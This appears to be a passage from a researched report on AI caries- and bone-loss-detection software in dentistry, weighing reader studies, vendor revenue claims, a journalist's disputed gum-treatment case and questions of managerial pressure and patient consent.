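Pul and colleagues suggest that the kind of disease matters. Decay tends to progress and so prompts dentists to act, while choosing a treatment for a dark area at a root tip is more complicated. Dentists also know that panoramic X-rays are unreliable for these lesions and may prefer to wait for a better image. This could help explain the difference between Munich and Berlin. It would not explain the difference between Amsterdam and Berlin, because readers in both of those studies looked for early decay on bitewings.

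Differences in skill don't easily explain it either. Without AI, the Berlin dentists and the Amsterdam general dentists had the same sensitivity, but with AI it rose in Berlin and fell in Amsterdam. The two groups read different X-rays, so equal sensitivity may not mean equal skill. All the Amsterdam readers had ties to one dental school, which may teach caution about faint shadows, but that training would have affected their readings both with and without AI.

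The software version is a more plausible explanation, and it supports the idea that the operating point matters. The program assumed in the Berlin team's 2020 cost model found more early lesions and made far more false marks than the one tested in Amsterdam. If version 1.0.4 behaved like the program in the cost model, the Berlin dentists saw many more marks than the Amsterdam readers, on both real lesions and sound surfaces. Neither study compared the two versions on the same X-rays. The Amsterdam program's performance is not unusual, though, since Kayali and colleagues note that some programs do poorly on subtle enamel lesions despite high specificity.

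The timing of the marks may also have contributed. The Berlin dentists switched on the overlay just after reading the plain X-ray. To drop a lesion they have just noticed, dentists must reverse a fresh opinion, so marks that appear at that point are more likely to add findings than remove them. The Amsterdam readers had given their unaided answers at least four weeks before they saw the marks. But the ADEPT dentists saw their program's arrows from the start and still marked far more surfaces than dentists without it, so early marks evidently don't make dentists cautious when there are many of them.

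Researchers could easily test the operating point directly by randomly assigning dentists to different settings of one program, with the same X-rays and instructions, and recording both findings and treatments. None of the trials described here did so. The evidence makes it likely that the setting affects how much disease dentists report, but can't establish how large the effect is.

### Following a wrong mark

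Two experiments on gum disease show more directly that some readers accept a program's mistakes. They concern bone loss between the roots of a molar, which can affect whether a dentist recommends gum surgery.

Glick, Clayton and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making*, asked 41 dental students in Houston whether each of five molars had lost bone. Twenty also saw a program's markings, which were correct for four of the teeth. On the fifth, tooth 18 in the American numbering, the program marked bone loss where three experienced gum specialists had agreed there was none. Students who saw this mark were significantly more likely to report bone loss on that tooth than those who didn't, even though the researchers had told them the program was about 80% accurate.

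The two groups did not differ significantly on the four teeth that the program got right. The program therefore caused a detectable error but no detectable benefit, although five teeth are too few to judge its overall value. The students answered an online survey on their own computers, under conditions Glick and colleagues could not control.

*AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a larger randomized experiment with 60 dental faculty members and 62 students, published in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making* in 2026. The 41 participants without AI were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the 40 who saw marks on the image and 84.4% for the 41 who read the program's findings as text. These differences were not statistically significant, so the paper's title is stronger than the overall result. However, students who saw the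 marks agreed significantly more often with wrong recommendations on certain difficult cases, again including a tooth 18.

Faculty members who saw the marks reported less confidence afterwards than students did. Yesil suggests the software may have conflicted with their clinical intuition. Lower confidence could lead a dentist to look again, which would help, or to accept the software's marks.

The other studies offer less clear support than these experiments might for the idea that experience protects dentists from automation bias. In Amsterdam, radiologists lost as much sensitivity as general dentists, and in Munich the most experienced dentists lost the most. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation*, a review of AI for root-tip lesions on three-dimensional scans, describes one study that grouped readers by experience, in which the most experienced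 dentist did slightly worse with AI. None of the studies in that review examined automation bias.

Experience may protect dentists more against the software's wrong marks than against its missed lesions. A wrong mark draws attention to a particular tooth, and an experienced dentist who studies that tooth can see that it is healthy, but a lesion the software leaves unmarked doesn't prompt a second look.

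### Where dentists look

The Amsterdam researchers suggest that dentists trusted the surfaces the software left unmarked and so examined them less closely. They cite eye-tracking results from Berlin as evidence that the marks narrow a dentist's search. There, dentists using the software looked fewer times at teeth that had neither decay nor fillings.

This only partly supports the explanation, because Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues grouped the teeth by what the experts had found, not by what the software had marked. Looking less at teeth that really are healthy does no harm. The explanation holds for the Amsterdam results only if dentists look less at decayed teeth that the software has missed, and the published comparisons don't separate those teeth.

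The recordings suggest that the display's design affects where dentists look. Although their task was to find new decay, their eyes settled on filled teeth a median of 68 times per image with the software, compared with 47 without it. The blue areas marking fillings were usually larger than the red ones marking decay, and the researchers think their size and contrast drew the dentists' attention. They also suggest that the red marks may have made decay easier to find, leaving dentists more time for the rest of the image.

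Dentists with the software also took a median of 6.7 seconds to look at a tooth with decay in the outer enamel, compared with 17.1 seconds without it. Saving that time would be useful for the lesions that dentists most often miss, but the difference was based on only 19 readings and was not statistically significant.

### Who chooses the setting

The following example shows how much the software's operating point could matter. A dentist examines 1,000 surfaces, of which 100 are decayed. Without software, the dentist has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. With it, both rates move halfway to the software's. The Amsterdam general dentists moved roughly halfway in sensitivity and somewhat more than halfway in specificity. The software's cautious setting has the accuracy measured in Amsterdam, and its sensitive setting has the representative rates from the review by Kayali and colleagues.

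| | Lesions found | False positives | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| With software, cautious setting | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| With software, sensitive setting | 79 | 63 | 142 |

Switching the software from the cautious to the sensitive setting would add 52 findings for the same dentist and patients. About 16 would be real lesions and 36 false positives. Someone reviewing the dentist's work on a single patient probably wouldn't notice the change.

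Vendors choose their products' default settings, and some let dentists change them. The program in the Munich trial had a standard mode and a high-sensitivity mode, and dentists could switch between them. A practice that earns money from each filling could choose the more sensitive mode and honestly justify it by the harm of missed decay. A practice paid a fixed sum per patient would have a financial reason to prefer the less sensitive mode.

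How companies show a product's value may also favour sensitive settings. Overjet's target for US clearance was a rise in dentists' sensitivity. The version of dentalXrai Pro tested in Amsterdam would have missed that target, even though general dentists made on average 11 fewer false positives with it. A company with the same target has good reason to make its software mark more suspected disease.

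A cautious setting also offers only limited protection against overtreatment. The readers in Amsterdam and Munich would not be treating the patients, so they had nothing to gain from keeping findings that the software left unmarked. A dentist paid per filling might keep such findings and still use the software's marks to support the others.

The Amsterdam researchers propose that programs show the depth of each lesion and the level of certainty for each part of the image. A dentist could then see that a signal is weak, instead of seeing either a definite outline or nothing. This might reduce the false confidence and missed enamel lesions found in their study. But the dentist would still have to decide how strong a signal must be to justify treatment.

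## A vendor's figures on treatment sold in 100 practices

The dentists in these trials earned nothing from the treatments they chose. For practices that do earn money from treatment, the available figures come mainly from companies that sell the software. The most detailed are in VideaHealth's *Dental AI*, a promotional white paper on 100 US practices that adopted its program. The practices belonged to 41 dental support organizations (DSOs), companies that own or manage many practices. VideaHealth analyzed data on 470,831 patients over nine months. It reports that the average practice's income from fillings, crowns and gum treatment rose by 13%, or $78,268 a year, after adoption.

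The company shortened its name to Videa in April 2026 and still offers the paper to potential customers. According to Videa's *Resources*, 90,000 clinicians use its software, and eight of the ten largest DSOs in North America are customers.

### More treatment for each treated patient

VideaHealth measured income as "net production", the dental trade's term for the value of completed treatment after discounts. Restorative treatment here mainly means fillings and crowns.

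| Average practice, per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,269 | 4,269 | None |
| Share who had restorative treatment | 21.3% | 21.6% | +0.3 points |
| Restorative income per treated patient | $546 | $605 | +11% |
| Total restorative income | $497,281 | $558,279 | +12% |
| Share who had gum treatment | 10.0% | 10.4% | +0.4 points |
| Gum treatment income per treated patient | $210 | $241 | +15% |
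| Total gum treatment income | $89,579 | $106,849 | +19% |

Before adoption, about 909 patients a year had restorative treatment. An extra $59 from each of them accounts for about $53,600, or 88%, of the $60,998 increase in restorative income. The rest came from about 14 more patients having restorative treatment. These were people the practice was already seeing, since the total number of patients in VideaHealth's table is the same before and after adoption, though the company calls them "net new".

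Higher prices do not explain the extra $59. The number of completed restorative treatments rose by 13%, slightly more than restorative income, so average income per treatment hardly changed. The number of treated patients rose by only about 1.5%, so treated patients had about 11% more treatments each, on average.

### More treatment planned than completed

Dentists planned 22% more restorative treatments after adoption, but patients completed only 13% more. For crowns, the increases were 25% planned and 13% completed, and for fillings 21% and 14%. If patients completed the treatments that dentists would have planned anyway at the same rate as before, they completed the extra fillings at about two thirds of that rate and the extra crowns at about half. Planned and completed gum treatments both rose by 22%.

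Some patients may have doubted the extra findings or put off treatment for a tooth that did not hurt. Insurers may have refused to pay, or dentists may have changed their minds after another look. Timing could also matter, because VideaHealth counted completed treatments three months after the last patient entered the analysis. If patients from the earlier period had longer to return, the comparison understates how often patients completed treatment after adoption.

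Patients limit overtreatment to some extent by declining treatment. But they can't tell which of the extra fillings they need, so they may refuse a necessary one as readily as an unnecessary one.

### Whether the software caused the increase

The white paper has no control group of practices without the software. VideaHealth compared results year over year, which accounts for seasonal changes, and argues that its large dataset controls for other changes, such as staff turnover. A large sample averages out events that affect practices at random, such as a dentist leaving one office, but not changes that many practices share. A DSO that buys new software may also train its staff to present treatment plans or extend its opening hours, and either could raise treatment in all its practices at once.

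VideaHealth says it selected the practices "semi-randomly", with an asterisk but no footnote to explain the term. If it left out customers who had dropped the software, the remaining practices would tend to be the ones with good results. If DSOs tried the software first in practices that were having a bad year, income would probably have recovered without it.

As a further check, VideaHealth looked at the rest of the practices' work. Restorative and gum treatment made up about 68% of their income, and every other category grew too. This broad growth reasonably answers the objection that patients merely spent on crowns what they would otherwise have spent on implants. VideaHealth also treats it as evidence that AI caused the growth, but it weakens that claim. If income from braces rises along with income from fillings, the likely causes include factors unrelated to marks for decay, such as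 higher fees or better staffing.

A better comparison would subtract the growth in the other categories. If they had grown by 8%, for example, the software could account for only about 5 of the 13 percentage points. The white paper doesn't give their growth rates. Even this method would be imperfect, because a mark for deep decay can also lead to a root canal or an extraction, which belong to other categories.

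Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. A hundred practices with 4,269 patients each would have 426,900 patients a year, about 44,000 fewer than VideaHealth says it analyzed in nine months. For April to June, VideaHealth reports 27% growth in restorative and gum income, about twice the headline rate. The practices may have been seeing more patients by then, and an increase of about 12% would explain the gap, but it would also mean the practices were expanding for other reasons. VideaHealth claims "a high level of significance" without giving a statistical test or a margin of error.

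Still, the software probably caused some of the increase. Fluent's *AAE 2025 Corporate Conference* (2025), a presentation of US dental market data, forecast 1.8% more procedures per treated patient in 2025 than in 2024. The forecast covers all procedures and probably a different period, but an 11% rise in restorative treatments per treated patient is well above it. Planned treatments also rose more than completed ones, which suggests a change in how dentists diagnosed or planned, since longer opening hours alone would have raised completed treatments at least as much. In the randomized Berlin trial, AI led dentists to choose more drilling. VideaHealth's data can't show whether the software caused 2 percentage points of the growth or all 13.

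### What Pearl and Overjet report

Pearl, whose Second Opinion competes with VideaHealth's program, reports a similar gain of $67,000 to $72,000 a year per clinic. One of its two pilots compared 31 offices' results over eight or more weeks with their own results a year earlier. The other ran for 11 weeks and compared 12 offices that used the software with 5 that did not.

The second pilot has a control group, which VideaHealth's analysis lacks. But the group has only five offices, so one unusual office could change the result considerably. Pearl also doesn't say how it assigned offices to the groups or publish their separate results. Both pilots were short, so the annual figures depend on the first weeks being typical of a whole year.

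Pearl reports that diagnoses across the network had been falling by 2% and rose by 9.6% with the software. It describes this change as an improvement in "diagnostic consistency", but diagnoses can increase without becoming more consistent. Pearl attributes the earlier fall to rushed appointments and wavering confidence among clinicians, but healthier patients would also have fewer diagnoses.

Pearl promises "$260M in New Revenue" in the title of its case study. This is a projection for a network of 600 clinics, at up to $432,000 each, and most of it depends on a second product that searches patient records for untreated disease. A dentist may properly monitor an enamel lesion instead of treating it. Unless the product excludes such lesions, it would present this good care as lost income.

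Overjet advertises a 25% increase in the treatment patients accept and $44,000 a month in "care opportunities" that its software highlights. Its sales sheet quotes a practice owner who says the subscription was paid for by a single filling that he or she "never would have seen before." VideaHealth, which sells a similar product, advertises up to $100,000 a month in additional treatment opportunities per practice, or $1.2 million a year. Such opportunities are not income. The average practice in the white paper earned roughly $0.9 million a year from all its treatment before adoption, and VideaHealth reports a gain of $78,268 there.

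Individual success stories are even less informative. Pearl reports that income per patient rose from about $27 to $137 at one of ten offices in a pilot at Onsite Dental. Across the network, treatment per patient rose by an average of 20%, and Pearl says there was no benefit at offices where clinicians did not take up the software. That pattern is some evidence that the software had an effect, but clinicians who are keen to use it may also be keener to propose treatment.

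In *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Moezzi and Hofmann (2026) examined marketing by Pearl, Overjet, VideaHealth and Diagnocat, which is more active in Europe. They found no information from any of the four companies on the possible harms of unnecessary examinations or treatment. They chose material that seemed relevant to their ethical questions, so their study can't show how common each kind of message is.

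### Missed disease or needless treatment

Even if the software caused the whole increase, the income figures would be the same whether or not patients needed the extra treatment. In this invented example, two practices each go from 100 fillings to 113.

| | Both practices before | Practice A after | Practice B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillings that patients needed | 90 | 103 | 92 |
| Needless fillings | 10 | 10 | 21 |
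| Total | 100 | 113 | 113 |

A practice that used the software to find disease it had been missing could report the same growth to a vendor as a practice that doubled its needless fillings.

An increase of this size could easily come from treating disease that dentists would otherwise have missed. In Overjet's 2023 bitewing test, dentists found about 17% more dentin lesions with the software than without it. If dentists filled only lesions that deep, their fillings could rise by about as much as the 14% in the white paper. When VideaHealth announced its US clearance in 2022, it reported that dentists using its software missed 43% fewer lesions and made 15% fewer false detections on average. The company expected this to save patients money by reducing unnecessary invasive treatment.

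Michael Scialabba, chief clinical officer of the DSO 42 North Dental and a founding member of VideaHealth's AI Leadership Council, also defends early detection. In Dental Products Report's *VideaHealth's Comprehensive Study Highlights Many Benefits of Dental AI*, he says it allows "less expensive minimally invasive care." If he is right, the extra spending now could prevent root canals and crowns later.

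In *Avoid Missed Dental Diagnoses & Treatments With AI*, Mahanam (2025), Overjet's head of product for dental practices, likewise warns that undetected decay can lead to pain and lost teeth, and that missed diagnoses affect "both patient health and practice revenue." He cites a study in which Overjet's software was more sensitive than clinicians without more false positives, and concludes that this means no unnecessary treatment. That doesn't follow, because a dentist can correctly detect an enamel lesion and then drill it needlessly.

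Needless treatment could produce the same increase. The Berlin dentists chose to drill early dentin lesions about a fifth more often with AI, although they had not become significantly better at finding them. Some of that drilling may have been justified, but the result shows that treatment can increase without dentists finding more disease.

The share of patients treated rose by only 0.3 percentage points. At the rates in Overjet's 2023 test, software would add about 34 false positives per 100 patients with no decay. If dentists had drilled one in twenty of these, the share of patients treated would have risen by more than one percentage point. VideaHealth's program may produce fewer false positives, and some patients may have had no new X-rays. Even so, the small rise suggests that dentists rejected most false positives in patients with no decay, or that patients declined the fillings.

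It is less informative about patients who already needed treatment, who accounted for most of the growth. Decay tends to occur in the same people, so missed lesions are likely to be in patients who already need a filling. But a doubtful lesion is also easier to add to the treatment plan when the patient is already coming back for an injection.

Early detection explains the figures for crowns less well. A crown covers a tooth that has lost much of its structure, whereas detection software helps most with small lesions. Early detection should therefore increase fillings more than crowns, but planned crowns rose by 25% and planned fillings by 21%. Dentists may have found decay around large old fillings, or used the software's marks to explain crowns they already considered necessary. They may also have proposed crowns for teeth that needed only a filling. This evidence is weak, because completed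 crowns and fillings rose by nearly equal amounts.

If treatment increases because the software finds missed disease, the increase should also shrink over time. A practice that starts using the software may find several years' worth of overlooked decay, but it can treat each lesion only once. After that it should find mostly new lesions, early enough for smaller treatments. VideaHealth, however, presents a nine-month result as annual growth. A decline would not prove that the fillings had been necessary, though, because a dentist also runs out of doubtful surfaces to fill.

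Vendors can also profit from early detection when dentists do not drill. Videa's *Preventive dentistry at scale* (2026) describes an Aspen Dental practice that sells Curodont, a drill-free treatment for early decay. Within 90 days, the number of tooth sites that patients agreed to treat rose from 16 to 275 a month, and the treatment brought in more than $83,000 of additional income over five months. Videa describes this as one of the chain's top practices for Curodont, so the result is not typical, but it shows that charging for drill-free treatment of early lesions can be profitable. A patient with a false positive would still pay for unnecessary treatment, but the tooth would stay intact.

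### Data that could settle the question

The practices' own X-rays show roughly how deep each lesion was when the dentist drilled it. If most of the additional fillings were in lesions that had reached the middle of the dentin, the software would mostly have found disease that needed a filling, but if most were in enamel lesions, most would be overtreatment under the American Dental Association's guideline. Whether lesions in the outer dentin needed filling would remain disputed.

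Independent dentists could also reread X-rays from before and after adoption, without seeing the AI marks or knowing when an image was taken or which teeth the practice treated. If they agreed with a smaller share of the fillings done after adoption, that would suggest more needless treatment. They would also have to read X-rays of untreated teeth to tell whether the practice was missing less disease. They could not examine the patients, but this limitation would apply equally to both periods.

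Records of root canals, extractions and replaced fillings over several years would show whether patients benefited. Researchers would need to count these for all patients, including those without fillings, and compare the results with those from similar practices that had not adopted the software. Looking only at how long fillings last would be misleading, because a filling in a healthy tooth may last many years, and a practice that drills healthy teeth could therefore appear to do excellent work.

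A comparison with salaried dentists would help separate the effect of the software from the effect of the fee. If both groups found more lesions with AI but only dentists paid by the procedure placed many more fillings, the fee would be the likely reason. If fillings rose equally in both groups, the cause would more likely be better detection or deference to the software. Researchers would need to assign the software at random or compare similar patients, since salaried clinics often serve people with more untreated decay.

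### No independent study of treatment volumes

A search of PubMed, arXiv and the wider web in December 2026 found no independent study that used insurance claims or health records to measure how much treatment dentists provide after their practices adopt dental AI. Sahoo and colleagues reviewed research up to January 2025 and also found no economic study based on practice records. They call for studies in real practices at several sites.

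Apple Tree Dental, a non-profit organization in Minnesota, could provide a useful comparison with DSOs. Public programmes insure more than 85% of its patients and pay less than the care costs, so it has little to gain from extra fillings. It introduced Overjet's software with the help of a grant. *Artificial intelligence-produced radiographic enhancements in dental clinical care* (Slashcheva, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of its staff before and after they used the software. Beforehand, 47% of the responding dentists expected it to improve diagnostic accuracy, but only 28% later felt that it had. The share who thought it made patients more likely to accept treatment fell from 37% to 28%.

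Fewer than 20 dentists answered each of these questions, and they may not have been the same people both times. Slashcheva and colleagues did not measure treatment, and they call for more research on whether AI changes what dentists recommend. Apple Tree's database covers 5.8 million procedures for more than 206,000 patients, so researchers could use it to compare treatment before and after the software arrived.

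## Joanna Stern's disputed gum treatment, and AI findings as a sales tool

Joanna Stern's account shows how an AI finding can become a treatment proposal to one patient, which figures for whole practices can't show. Stern, a technology journalist formerly at *The Wall Street Journal*, tells the story in *I Am Not a Robot* (2026), her book about a year of using AI for almost everything. A new dentist showed her an X-ray marked by Pearl's software and proposed four sessions of gum treatment costing thousands of dollars. Other dentists told her she didn't need it. Stern concluded that some practices use AI to sell patients more treatment. Pearl's chief executive published a reply.

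### One patient and several opinions

Stern told the story on the podcast *Hard Fork*, in an episode transcribed as StationLM's *Can the U.S. Rein in Prediction Markets?* (2026). Her teeth weren't bothering her, and she had never needed gum treatment before. The software showed plaque build-up. The first dentist also took measurements and said they confirmed the need for treatment.

Stern called the treatment a deep cleaning, which usually means scaling and root planing, the removal of tartar (hardened plaque) from the roots below the gum line. Tartar can show up on an X-ray, but that isn't enough to show that a patient needs a deep cleaning. The need depends largely on how much bone the patient has lost and on the depth of the pockets between gum and tooth, which a dentist measures with a thin probe.

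In a second interview, on The Jordan Harbinger Show, Stern said that one of the other dentists had the same software and agreed that it showed tartar. He took his own measurements and saw no need for a deep cleaning. She never had the gum treatment, but she did get a filling for a cavity that the software had shown clearly.

This is one patient's account, and Stern gave no pocket depths in either interview, so outsiders can't tell which dentist was right. Her lack of symptoms doesn't show that her gums were healthy, because gum disease often causes no pain. Jordan Harbinger, the host, said he suspected a sales pitch when a new dentist told him he needed a deep cleaning, but a second dentist agreed that he needed it. The cleaning removed what he described as years of build-up that his former dentist had considered acceptable. An unexpected treatment recommendation can therefore mean that the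 previous dentist did too little.

Some coverage went further than Stern. Landymore, in *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work*, wrote that all the other dentists disagreed with the AI's analysis, although at least one accepted that there was tartar. The article also quotes Stern under its headline as saying "It's happening almost everywhere", but in the interview she was talking about dentists' use of AI, not overselling.

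### Pearl's reply

Ophir Tanz, Pearl's chief executive, replied in *AI in Dentistry* two weeks after the *Hard Fork* episode (Tanz, 2026). He argues that the software flags areas for review but does not diagnose, which only the dentist may do. In his view, Stern's dentists agreed that there was plaque and disagreed only on how to treat it.

He adds that dentists disagreed widely before they had AI. When Pearl asked 136 dentists to review 11 X-rays, they were never unanimous, and they agreed on any given problem less than half the time. *AI Dental X-Ray Software*, an article by the coaching firm Bulletproof Dental Practice, reports that the treatment they proposed ranged from $300 to $36,000. Dental Tribune's *Artificial intelligence a gift to dentists* describes a similar result from 1997, when a *Reader's Digest* writer visited 50 dentists and received plans costing from under $500 to nearly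 $30,000.

Tanz also argues that dentists often treat disease that patients can't yet feel, so even good preventive advice can seem financially motivated. He writes that patients pay extra for AI to check their mammograms but distrust the same kind of early detection at the dentist's. He thinks Stern's case turned out well in one respect, because the coloured marks let her see the finding and question her dentists about it.

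Much of this is persuasive. In Zurich, 28% of the dentists who saw a test patient recommended needless fillings without using any AI. If Stern had tartar where the software marked it, the software made no error.

However, Stern's account doesn't support Tanz's claim that the dentists agreed on the diagnosis as well as the finding. The finding was tartar, and the diagnosis was gum disease serious enough for a deep cleaning. A dentist who saw the tartar, measured the gums and found no need for a deep cleaning probably disagreed with the diagnosis and not only the treatment. Tanz also cites a study in which Pearl's software was 94% accurate for tooth decay, but tooth decay was not in dispute.

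The 136 dentists in the test had only X-rays, so the test probably overstates how much they would disagree about a patient they could examine. If dentists do disagree this much, software that makes any dentist's plan more convincing will sometimes make patients more likely to accept the wrong one.

Schuhmacher (2026), Pearl's director of clinical AI, later conceded in *Dentistry's Trust Problem* that Stern's concern about AI driving dentists to upsell "may sometimes be true", but she holds the dentist responsible. She adds that two dentists can reasonably differ. For example, she might monitor a small area of decay in a patient who comes every six months and cleans their teeth well, while a colleague might treat it to prevent later problems.

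### How Pearl advertises the software

Landymore quotes a promise on Pearl's website that practices will find 37% more disease and provide 24% more care. Moezzi and Hofmann found that Pearl also advertised higher case acceptance, the share of proposed treatment that patients agree to. The claimed increases were 37% for scaling and root planing, 34% for crowns and 19% for fillings. In other material, Pearl said that the software's images make it "harder for patients to question" a treatment plan.

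The promise of more care is compatible with Tanz's statement that dentists make the diagnosis, because more patients may need treatment if the software helps dentists find more disease. But Pearl can't credit its software with additional treatment when selling to dentists and then, when a patient complains, say the software has nothing to do with treatment decisions.

The advertising about case acceptance is harder to reconcile with Tanz's reply. He presents Stern's further questions as a benefit of the software, but a practice that tracks case acceptance would count her refusal as a failure. An image that makes a plan harder to question would also have made her less likely to seek another opinion.

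### When managers can see untreated findings

Stern also spoke to dental office workers who feared losing their jobs if she named them. They told her their bosses looked at AI reports and asked why a dentist had not drilled a tooth or sold a gum treatment. She said this happened at many dental support organizations (DSOs). When dentists said they wanted to wait and see, managers told them to treat the patient now. In the interviews, Stern didn't say how many people told her this or which companies they worked for.

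Without AI, a dentist who decides not to treat a faint shadow may record nothing, so a manager never learns of the decision. If the software stores its marks, a manager can compare them with the treatment records and list every finding the dentist left untreated. An employed dentist may then have to justify leaving a marked tooth alone to someone who controls their pay, hours or contract, but would not have to justify treating it.

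The earlier rule for when to drill can include this pressure. Let *c* be the weight the dentist gives to the trouble of leaving a marked tooth untreated. The dentist then fills a marked tooth when

*p* > (*H* − *f* − *c*) / (*B* + *H*).

As before, *p* is the chance that the tooth needs a filling, *B* the benefit of a needed filling, *H* the harm of a needless one and *f* the weight of the fee. The next table uses the same invented values of 100 for *B* and 60 for *H*, with *f* set to 30 where there is a fee and *c* set to 15 where managers ask questions.

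| Dentist's situation | Threshold for a marked tooth | Threshold for an unmarked tooth |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, no questions from managers | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Salary, questions about untreated marks | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| Fees, no questions from managers | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Fees, questions about untreated marks | 9.4% | 18.8% |

A salary therefore doesn't fully protect patients if the employer profits from treatment and can see what the dentist leaves untreated. The pressure to treat applies only to teeth the software marks, so a more sensitive setting would extend it to more teeth. In the practice's records, this pressure could also look like automation bias, because a dentist who distrusts the software but wants to avoid questions would treat marked teeth more readily, just as a dentist who trusts it too much would.

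Managers can have good reasons to look at these reports. Becker's Dental's *Is AI good or bad for business?* argues that AI makes care more transparent and consistent, and that dentists would want to know if their own work was below standard. Such a report might have identified the dentist who left years of build-up on Harbinger's teeth. A senior dentist could reasonably ask why a colleague keeps leaving deep decay untreated. The risk is greatest when the person asking has a revenue target and doesn't accept monitoring the tooth as an alternative to treating it. A manager who also questioned fillings in teeth that the software had left unmarked would put some pressure on dentists to treat less.

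Vendors provide at least some of the data that managers would need. Slashcheva and colleagues report that Overjet regularly sent Apple Tree Dental, the Minnesota non-profit, figures on how much each clinic used Overjet's software. Overjet later added a dashboard that included treatment acceptance. The researchers mention no pressure to treat more, but a company with revenue targets could use similar figures to exert such pressure.

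### What employed dentists report

The closest support for Stern's unnamed sources comes from *AI in Dental Radiographs*, Dentaltown magazine's summary of a discussion on its forum for dentists. Several dentists employed at DSOs described pressure from non-clinical staff, especially office managers, who used AI results to question their diagnoses or push for more treatment. Participants also reported frequent false positives, for example where neighbouring teeth overlapped in the image or an old filling looked dark. Many others liked the software and said it helped them explain problems to patients.

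The two sets of complaints make it likely that managers at some practices question employed dentists about untreated AI findings, but they can't show how common this is. The summary gives no numbers. People with a grievance are more likely to post on a forum or talk to a journalist, while employees who fear for their jobs may stay silent. There appears to be no published survey of how often this happens.

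Dentists complained about corporate control before they had this software. In ADA News' *Should we fear corporate dentistry?*, a dentist who had become less hostile to DSOs recalls that the early ones "heavily curtailed" dentists' use of their own judgement when offering treatment. AI reports could strengthen that control by giving managers without dental training a specific finding to cite.

### Whether coloured marks persuade patients

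Vendors tend to treat a patient's refusal as a problem to solve. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate DSO Growth*, a presentation by Nirgudkar and Inam, one of whom is Overjet's chief executive, lists the 52% of treatment plans that patients don't accept among the challenges for dental practices. Some of those patients probably need the treatment, but others may be right to refuse. VideaHealth's guide to raising acceptance, quoted by Moezzi and Hofmann, tells dentists "don't just share the diagnosis - show it".

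The best controlled evidence on showing patients AI-marked X-rays comes from a Berlin study, *Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* (Kosan, Krois and colleagues, 2022). It asked 140 dental patients to imagine that they had an advanced cavity and needed a filling costing about €80. They first saw an X-ray with an arrow pointing to the decay. Then they saw it again beside a copy on which dentalXrai's software had coloured the decay red, and read that the dentist agreed with the program.

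The red marking made patients significantly more likely to say they could see the decay. It did not significantly change their trust in the dentist's decision, their understanding of why they needed treatment or how well informed they felt. Most already trusted the dentist, so there was little room for improvement. The study was also sized to detect a difference in whether patients could see the decay, so it could have missed a small effect on trust.

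This result is some evidence against the fear that a coloured picture overrides patients' judgement. But the decay was advanced and the filling appropriate, so the study doesn't show how patients react when a mark is wrong or the treatment is doubtful. The patients had no real decision to make and no bill to pay. They always saw the arrow first, so a second look may have helped them see the decay. One of the researchers, Schwendicke, co-founded the company that sold the software.

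Slashcheva and colleagues surveyed 25 Apple Tree patients who had seen AI marks on their own X-rays. All found the marks at least slightly helpful. One patient said it is hard to follow a dentist who describes "a little grey". Twenty-three (92%) planned to follow the recommended treatment, although the paper's conclusion mistakenly says all 25 did.

The 92% doesn't show that the marks persuaded anyone. The study had no comparison group of patients who saw plain X-rays, and many of the 25 might have agreed anyway. The provider who had just recommended the treatment handed them the form and guided them through the questions, which would have made saying no awkward. The researchers also didn't check whether the patients came back for treatment.

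After using the software, fewer of Apple Tree's staff thought it made patients more likely to accept treatment. The share fell from 74% to 26% among dental assistants and from 50% to 14% among hygienists, though only seven hygienists answered the second survey. In VideaHealth's 100 practices, patients completed a smaller share of planned treatment after the practices adopted the software. These results fit poorly with advertised claims of large gains in acceptance, although the share in VideaHealth's practices may also have fallen because dentists started to propose more doubtful treatment.

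### What patients need to know before they agree

Mihut, Cristache and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research*, reviewed 30 sources on consent. The sources consistently advise dentists who use AI to tell patients so, and to explain how uncertain its results are and who is responsible for the decision. Mihut and colleagues also warn that patients may give AI too much authority. Most of the sources make ethical or legal arguments, and they offer little evidence on how such disclosures affect patients.

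A coloured outline can overstate certainty because it may look the same whether the software calculated a high or low probability of disease. In the earlier example of 1,000 tooth surfaces, the software made 169 marks, and only 88 were on decayed surfaces. A patient who saw one of those marks on a screen could not tell whether the surface was decayed.

The dentist's agreement with the AI can reassure the patient more than it should. Stern described how hard it is to argue with a dentist who says that both dentist and AI see the problem, but the dentist may not have formed a separate opinion. Suppose a dentist reads the X-ray before seeing the software's marks, finds 70% of decayed surfaces and wrongly reports decay on 5% of sound ones. If the dentist's errors are unrelated to the software's, the two would agree on about 62 of the 88 correct marks and 4 of the 81 false ones, so 94% of the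 findings they share would be real. A dentist who simply accepts all 169 marks could just as truthfully tell the patient that the AI agrees, but only 52% of those shared findings would be real.

The true figure for most dentists probably lies between these extremes, partly because the same shadow can mislead both the dentist and the software. To give valid consent, a patient would need to know what the dentist found apart from the software's marks, and what would probably happen if they waited. Stern would have needed to know her pocket depths and the likely result of cleaning better at home and then having them measured again. The marked X-ray could show her tartar but could not provide either piece of information.

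Moezzi and Hofmann propose a checklist with similar aims. They say dentists should explain that AI can both miss disease and mark too much, include prevention or monitoring among the options, and remind patients that they may decline or ask someone else. Dentists should also avoid talking about acceptance rates and financial return.

### When persuasion is justified

Moezzi and Hofmann object mainly that companies market a diagnostic aid as a sales tool. They argue that a patient who agrees to treatment because a computer image seems beyond dispute has not made a properly informed choice, and that the treatment may do more harm than good. They also worry that dentists who learn to measure success by accepted treatment will come to think of themselves as salespeople. They compare the marketing to "selling sickness", in which companies expand demand for treatment by lowering the threshold for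 what counts as disease.

Their evidence is about advertising, not about what dentists say to patients. A dentist may buy software because of a promised return and still explain its findings fairly. They accept that AI images can properly help convince reluctant patients who need treatment. Someone with deep decay and no pain may refuse a filling out of distrust and later lose the tooth, so a dentist who never tried to persuade patients would fail some of them.

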